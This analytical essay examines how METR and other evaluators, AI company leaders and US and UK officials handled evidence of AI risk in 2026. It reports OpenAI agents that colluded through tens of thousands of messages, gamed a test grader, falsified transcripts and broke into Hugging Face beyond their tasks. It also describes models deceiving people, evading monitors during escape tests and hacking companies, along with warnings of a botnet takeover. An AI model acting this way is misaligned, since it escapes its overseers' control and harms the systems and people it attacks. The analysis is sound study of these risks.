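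METR's time horizon method is a good example of a verifiable problem because outsiders have checked it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less secure. If the human times were off by as much as people usually differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 or 92 hours.

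Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take them two minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for AI than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the time-horizon graph.

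The most serious criticism is about what kind of work the tasks represent. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on how models perform in those companies' own work. He estimates that in September the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes for its real work. The true gap could be much smaller, because Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a different index and employees may give a model jobs that are impossible or badly explained, but these problems would have to be very large to account for all of it.

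METR had found that models do worse on messy tasks, and its November update tested models on some tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new AI tests for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. METR therefore has a strong record on the direction and rough speed of progress on well-defined technical tasks, and a much weaker one on how soon AI could do a whole job.

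### Who used the graph

Forecasters used the graph to estimate when more powerful AI would arrive, and investors used it too. In January 2026 the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital extrapolated METR's trend in an essay, *2026: This is AGI*, that urged founders to build products around long-running agents.

This use suggests that the graph may have done more to speed up AI than to spread concern about it. A safety researcher may see a line heading towards systems that nobody can supervise, while an investor may see a forecast of how many hours of paid work a product will soon replace, from a source more believable than a company's sales department. The graph also gives AI companies a score to compete on.

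There are good replies to this. By the end of 2025, three AI companies were already taking in about $30 billion a year, which investors would surely have noticed without METR. The companies also knew how well their own models performed before METR published anything, so the graph mainly informed outsiders. METR keeps some of its tasks private, which makes it harder to train a model to pass them.

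These replies make it unlikely that the graph caused much of the investment. But the first reply is also a reason to think the graph had less influence on officials. If investors learned most of what they needed to know from revenue, officials may have learned much of what they needed to know from using a chatbot. The graph probably influenced both groups somewhat, but determining which effect was larger would require evidence of what each group would have done without it.

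### The attack on Hugging Face

Since July 2026, METR has also been able to tell officials about an incident it investigated. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems while taking a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to look into it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did and why.

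On 8 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep apart. Faults in the test made many agents' tasks impossible. Some of these agents found a way to leave messages for others, and over the next five days roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared ways to fool the program that scored the test. About 700 later joined the attack, mostly to find out how that program worked, even though they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

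The attack was also unnecessary. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers, but they believed the scoring program would check their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to falsify the transcripts. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up such a check.

### Six days at OpenAI

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. Their 91-page report came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

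OpenAI decided which dates and questions the investigation would cover. It excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to its own infrastructure. It could also remove any non-public information from the report, although METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from cases marked in the text. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long for the investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small passages that the agents had successfully falsified.

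METR admitted in a footnote that it had worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some of its decisions about wording and redactions, though it stood by its conclusions. The footnote is evidence of honesty, because an organisation that wanted to mislead its readers would be unlikely to volunteer this. But it also shows that METR is limited by its need for companies to invite it back, and a company that has had an accident can choose not to.

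One reader of the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for this, and wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, which doesn't need an airline's permission to investigate a crash.

### What the witnesses told the Senate

Chris Painter, METR's president, was one of five witnesses at a Senate hearing on 30 September. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *Rogue AI* (2026) page lists the hearing as "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Two of the other witnesses were Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deception by AI models, and Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecast of chatbots and agents had largely come true.

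| Witness | From observation | About the future |
|---|---|---|
| Painter | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, and agents spent days trying to hide their cheating | How officials could better anticipate further incidents |
| Hobbhahn | Models already deceive people knowingly, and one reasoned partly in language that researchers could not follow | Leading companies could have fully automated AI researchers within two years |
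| Kokotajlo | AI writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, and models sometimes hide that they are pursuing other goals | A 50% chance by the end of 2028 that AI automates the whole research process |

Painter stayed closest to claims that others could check. He began *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) by stressing that policymakers need reliable information about "what we have actually observed". Yet public accounts of even these observations differ. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that Painter put the number of agents launched at about 10,000, whereas METR's report says tens of thousands.

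Hobbhahn moved more freely between present and future. He called recent incidents "our warning shots" and said that people might be less lucky next time. *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (Hobbhahn, 2026) cited Anthropic's figures to support his claim that AI is improving faster than researchers can make it safe. Asked to speed up the training code for a small model, Claude made it 3 times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026. These figures are strong evidence of ability, but they do not measure how well safeguards are keeping up.

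Kokotajlo (2026) went furthest, arguing in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* that if companies let AI run AI research, people would depend on explanations written by the systems they were supposed to supervise, and might not notice a failure until too late. He also cited his record, telling the senators that the period when people could read a model's reasoning seemed to be ending, "as I predicted it would". This was fair because his prediction concerned the same trend, but the prediction gives less support to his view of what an unsupervised system would do.

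The witnesses' recommendations differed in a similar way. Hobbhahn wanted evaluators to work inside AI companies as those companies develop and use new models. This would also bring work to organisations like his own, Apollo, which already offers a monitoring product called Watcher. Kokotajlo wanted the companies to cut the share of computing power they use for AI research from about half to roughly 10%, which would be far more costly for them. He also criticised the terms of METR's investigation, which allowed it to examine only one incident. He compared this to inviting someone to Jurassic Park to study one death and forbidding questions about the other escaped dinosaurs.

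### How senators responded

Josh Hawley, the Republican who chaired the hearing, focused on who should pay for damage. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes his planned bill to make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, promoted a separate bill he wrote with Hawley that would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI for risks including loss of control. These proposals draw on familiar law on dangerous products, and a senator can support them without accepting anyone's forecast.

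When the discussion turned to slowing AI down, senators talked about China. Joni Ernst, a Republican, said that China would not pause even if America did. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let AI agents operate without controls. That argument was about what the Chinese government would do, so nothing in METR's record could settle it.

President Trump preferred voluntary measures. The day before the hearing, he met AI executives, who signed a statement of safety commitments that he called "morally binding". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined Hawley's invitation to testify. The newsletter Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that none of the three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI had become law by early December. So the evaluators had gained access to senators and probably influenced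 what some of them believed, but they had not yet changed federal law.

### The record or the incident?

Leading AI companies and at least some people in Washington already took METR seriously before July. In the spring, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its report on risks at the leading companies (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026). In April, Painter discussed measurement on a podcast from American Compass, a conservative think tank (*Measuring Machine Intelligence with Chris Painter*, 2026).

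But Congress acted because of the attack. By 23 July, only days after OpenAI disclosed it and more than a month before METR published its findings, lawmakers had proposed one bill to let federal authorities halt AI models and another to require independent security audits, according to Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026). Further bills followed, including one for federal standards to identify AI agents and the people behind them, described in Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hawley had also written to Altman about opening an investigation, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

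The choice of witnesses also suggests that senators were more interested in the break-in than in records of measurement. If they had been selecting for such a record, they would have had little reason to invite a law professor and an executive from a firm that protects industrial equipment, but both make sense at a hearing about a break-in. METR's record and its contacts at OpenAI helped it get the investigation, which gave Painter facts that few others had. The hearing probably would not have happened without the attack, but it would have happened without METR, with someone else describing what the agents did and quite possibly relying more heavily on OpenAI's account.

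Other routes to senators hardly depended on measurement. Bernie Sanders, who according to Semafor was planning a bill to ban superintelligence, arranged a private briefing for 16 September. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* lists the speakers as Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, and Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's two investigators at OpenAI.

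### Who checks the evaluators?

METR's critics that September could question its independence without disputing its graph. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives thought evaluators were too close to the leading companies, and that critics had singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism. One of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the research group from which METR grew and recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading AI companies and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended.

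One complaint is that an evaluator with strong fears about AI might exaggerate the danger, and the other is that an evaluator with friends at OpenAI might play it down. An accurate time horizon doesn't rule out either bias, because a biased evaluator could still time tasks correctly, and others would soon catch it if it didn't. The doubts are about judgments that outsiders can't check by repeating the work, such as which incidents to pursue and how strongly to word a conclusion. Replacing METR would not remove the problem. The defence contractor Booz Allen also tests AI, but for paying clients, and Elon Musk's suggestion that AI companies review one another would put competitors in charge.

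In the autumn two companies gave evaluators more access. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees would have access much like that of its own staff. It compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the agreements OpenAI made in November with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators can publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

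Working inside a company for months should reveal much more than a six-day visit. But the comparison with bank examiners makes the arrangement look stronger than it is, because examiners have government authority and METR's staff are there by invitation. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) argues that gaining access is only part of the problem.

The AI Futures Project relied on METR's report of 5 November on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. The published version was heavily redacted, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence. Readers therefore had to take one of the year's most important findings largely on trust. METR's record makes that more reasonable than it would be for an unknown group, but the finding adds nothing to that record until others can check it.

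### From a successful test to loss of control

Government laboratories are less open to the charge of being too close to the companies, and their findings can still be alarming. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, published on 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that both models had compromised its most difficult simulated company network in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop them, and a setup mistake gave them extra access at the start. A well-defended company would be harder to break into, but the improvement over the earlier model is still striking.

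In the same month, the institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. It also found that recent models, when told to escape from weak simulated enclosures, more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. These findings support what Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo had told the Senate two months earlier about the decline of monitoring, and early signs like these can make part of a speculative warning verifiable.

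But the institute was testing what models can do when told to. For people to lose control of AI, a model would also have to act against its instructions, and people would have to fail to stop it in time. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that a model can act against its instructions. It is much less informative about whether people would fail to stop one, since the attack ended, but many of the agents stopped only because their runs ended.

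Writing in a personal capacity, Cotra (2026) makes the broader objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent", "to put it generously", and points out that researchers have no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have just taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is too early to talk mainly of outsiders "verifying" that a company is safe, because the companies' claims are too vague to verify or disprove. Her objection deserves extra weight because she is an evaluator, and evaluators would gain if people believed their tests could certify safety.

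Her objection is not a reason to wait. Cotra thinks companies should slow down when they need to, and governments restricted CFCs while the evidence on ozone was still incomplete. She wants evaluators to publish much more evidence, in enough detail for other scientists to reach their own conclusions and notice when an evaluator has been too friendly or done poor work. That would give METR a record on the questions legislators care about most, where it now has very little. Existing tests have already missed one important case. According to Kokotajlo, the models that attacked Hugging Face had reasonable-looking scores for good behaviour beforehand.

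## The AI companies' warnings of 2026

The companies that build the most powerful models know more about them than any evaluator does, and in 2026 their leaders began asking for slower progress. Those companies also have more money at stake in AI regulation than anyone else. A legislator may reasonably trust them about what AI can do and still wonder whether their warnings serve their own interests.

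### What the companies have proved

The companies' record is clearest in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof line by line. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Mathematicians had known since the 1990s that the theorem was true, so the agents' achievement was turning a very long human argument into a form with no gaps.

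Anthropic's model Fable also helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. According to the conjecture, if a function built from polynomials moves the points of a space around and stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, another polynomial function can undo it. A reader can check a counterexample by calculating the stretching factor and finding two points that the function sends to the same place, which means that no function can undo it. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

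On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of codes meant to resist quantum computers. One describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers judged that the attack does not break the current US standards, but they expected it to improve.

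These results show that the companies' models can do original technical work at the highest level. The cryptography papers are also directly relevant to one danger, since a model that finds new attacks could help someone break into protected systems. But a correct proof is no evidence about whether a model will pursue goals its makers never gave it, or whether they would notice in time. The companies' short record on those questions is mostly one of failure. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) lists several escapes from test environments in 2026, including OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and hacks of three companies by Anthropic's Claude models. These failures make the companies' warnings more believable, but they also make it harder to trust the companies' promises.

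### From July to November

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that it had 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. A copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows that 267 of them signed anonymously. Some company leaders also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

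The signatories feared that AI would speed up its own development beyond anyone's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support international work on "technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of progress across the industry, as quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. This was a modest request, because a government could fund research into how to slow AI development without actually slowing it.

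In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, left the industry. Coxon, who wanted a pause, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. He wrote on X that advanced systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower AI progress and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face attack had also shown what a more capable swarm of misbehaving agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan had three steps: outside evaluators working inside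 each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments.

Isaac's *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Their endorsements came within a span of nine hours, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

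Amodei had not always called for this. He signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, but in September 2026 he wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about controlling stronger models from the weak ones of the time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), published that January, he complained that some people had "called for extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". A warning is stronger evidence when it comes from someone who has previously declined to give it, so his restraint in 2023 counts slightly in favour of the later warning.

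The warning about a botnet has a date, unlike most warnings about AI. But Amodei wrote that a swarm "could be capable" of the takeover, and nobody will test that on the real internet. Evaluators could test smaller versions on simulated networks, as the UK AI Security Institute already does, if Amodei said which result would count. The prevention paradox also applies. Amodei runs one of the companies whose models might cause the harm, so if his plan works, the forecast will look like a false alarm.

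OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman had already said the Hugging Face attack forced a pause in training.

More detailed proposals came in November. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a five-part law, including risk assessments, outside audits and speed limits on AI that builds AI. He suggested that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed agreed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much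 smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), they suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Anthropic's Jared Kaplan published his company's figures on that measure but objected that it would be easy to game.

### Hoax or regulatory capture?

President Trump rejected the September warnings within two days. In posts on 14 September, he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and part of a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He grouped it with climate change and the investigation of his links with Russia, according to Basu's *I am the Hoax Buster* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who advises Trump on AI, blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex". He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the warnings were a coordinated operation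 linked to the coming election.

Neither man's argument relied on the companies' technical record, and a longer list of proofs would not have answered either of them. But Trump did ask when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, which was a good question.

American makers of CFCs came fairly close in 1986, when they accepted international controls that would also bind their European rivals. AI companies are in a similar position. Suppose each of two companies values racing while the other slows at 4, a joint slowdown at 3, a joint race at 2, and slowing alone at 1. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer a rule that slows them together. This is the *prisoner's dilemma* that Axios describes.

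A listener can't easily tell whether those numbers reflect fear of catastrophe or hope of easier profits. Companies that agree to compete less hard can spend less on computing power and worry less about being overtaken, so both an honest company and a cynical one might ask the government for common limits.

Sacks chose the cynical reading in November, when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's belief that regulation would ruin the same companies, although weak rules might protect companies that strong rules would hurt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a more careful version of the charge. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but points out that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the kinds of testing Anthropic already does, so rivals would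 have to change more than Anthropic would.

The best evidence for this charge is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress and that Politico published in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophic risk was imminent, and would have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Amodei's November outline was tougher because it would let the government block risky training. The private draft is probably a better guide than the outline to what Anthropic would have accepted a month earlier, and the change suggests that public criticism shifted the company's position.

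### Selling shares and changing the subject

The Associated Press offered a simpler explanation on 27 September, in an article that ABC News carried as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). According to the AP, the companies wanted influence before the midterm elections and money from investors before their stock offerings, and a reputation for caution might help with both. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

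Anthropic's reply about the timing is that Amodei co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" in 2016, long before there were any shares to sell. But this doesn't remove the commercial motive, because he has described one himself. In the strategy he calls a "race to the top", Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, attracts staff who care about it, and asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. Other companies then copy the practice. If this works, caution helps the business, as intended, and an observer can't tell from what the company publishes whether the strategy is sincere or a marketing campaign.

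In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while describing a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. American companies selling shares must disclose serious risks and can be sued for leaving them out, which makes the warning less remarkable. Investors still paid about $81 billion for Anthropic's shares on 19 November, in the largest initial offering on record.

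Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that existential risk was again drawing attention away from present dangers, such as military AI already used to kill people. She also thought the companies were more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, surveillance or hacking. Her criticism is weak on hacking, because Amodei gave an actual hack as one of his two main reasons for slowing down. It is stronger on data centres and the military, though Anthropic is a partial exception. Earlier in 2026 it had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then tried to label it a security risk.

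### What the companies gave up

A company that fears its own product should sometimes be willing to lose money over it.

| What the company did in 2026 | What it gave up | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April | About two months of wider sales, until it released a similar model with safeguards | Publicity for a model too powerful to sell |
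| Anthropic refused some military uses | Government business and goodwill | Keeping staff and customers who dislike such uses |
| OpenAI stopped its most advanced training for 11 days | A little progress | It had to repair its containment anyway |
| OpenAI delayed its stock offering | Early access to public investors | It was seeking at least $30 billion privately |
| Anthropic gave METR staff inside access | Some secrecy | Reassuring customers and regulators |

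Outsiders could partly check the first of these warnings, Anthropic's about Mythos. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but left open whether the model was much better at finding them. Anthropic's warning therefore holds up better than OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2.

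OpenAI's pause set it back much less than it might seem. According to METR's latest figures, the length of task that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. Even if all progress at OpenAI had stopped for 11 days, it would have lost a tenth of one doubling. The delay of 60 to 90 days that Amodei proposed in November would amount to between half and four-fifths of a doubling, but he wanted the law to impose it on everyone.

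Altman said OpenAI would not go public until it could "make confident safety decisions". On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the hacks began. The reported dismissal is some of the most damaging evidence about the company's motives, because the warnings came when heeding them would have been inconvenient and nobody outside the company was watching.

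Karpf thinks the decisive fact about Amodei is that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". A rough calculation suggests that this is weaker evidence than Karpf implies. Suppose 30% of sincerely worried companies and 5% of cynical ones would give up a stock offering. The first figure is low because a sincere company might think the money helps it stay ahead of more reckless rivals. Someone who began at even odds should become 86% confident that a company was sincere if it gave up the offering, but should drop only to 42% if it went ahead. If 90% of sincere companies and 70% of cynical ones would call for rules that bind everybody, such a call should raise confidence only to 56%.

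Coxon gave up the most in proportion to what he had, by leaving a company about to make its staff rich. His resignation is good evidence that he meant what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right about the end of the decade, since he had much the same information as hundreds of colleagues who signed the July letter and stayed.

### What the public believed

Americans were uneasy about AI long before the September warnings. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half said they were more concerned than excited about its growing use, up from 37% in 2021. A Gallup survey that year found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. Showing that the warnings shifted opinion would require asking the same question shortly before and after them, and even then the hacks might have caused the shift.

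Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (October 2026) compares August surveys of the company's staff and the American public. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. So the public had broadly accepted the abilities AI had already demonstrated without accepting the insiders' view of what would come next.

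Some also held other people's false alarms against AI researchers. Hendershott (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried AI*, writes from a century-old house on the seashore that, in her telling, Al Gore once said the ocean would swallow. She blames climate deadlines, pandemic messaging and warnings about cryptocurrency for her disbelief, and allows that the warnings about AI may be true. AI researchers made none of those earlier predictions. (Her flood insurance premiums have gone up a good deal, she admits, so her insurer may have a different view of the sea.)

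### What governments did

The companies already had plenty of access to Trump. Altman met him privately in the week before the posts about a hoax, and on 29 September the leaders of six companies met him at the White House and signed an accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, which created no legal duties, companies should monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee it all. Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start".

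Within about two weeks, Trump had gone from calling the danger a hoax to signing an accord about it. The hacks probably explain part of the change, since the accord specifically asks companies to ensure their models do not break into other systems. The accord is voluntary, which suited both Trump's dislike of regulation and the companies' interests. Amodei also credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which is closer to what he had asked for.

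The Hugging Face attack had prompted bills in Congress before the July letter. In October, the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, among other things.

The chief executives contributed even less to the state laws. California's has been in force since January 2026, and New York and Illinois had enacted theirs before September. On 4 September, eight days before Amodei's essay, the lead lawmakers behind the three laws called the models' recent behaviour a "warning shot" in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), and urged the companies to pace development together. The wording suggests they had read the employees' letter, but they gave the incidents as their reason for alarm. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation, a small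 amount for a company that has just raised $81 billion.

Expertise seems to have mattered most for the idea that AI is starting to build its own successors. The hacks did not show this, and much of the evidence comes from inside the companies. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control, independent checks and the disclosure of risks. Governments may find it easy to agree that humans should stay in charge. Burnham has indicated that the international principles should come before a British law, so the plan is not yet binding.

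The same idea appears in one of the three major proposals before Congress, the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer reports that none of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas Anthropic's private draft would have overridden some. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, at least six months after the period covered by Amodei's botnet warning ends.
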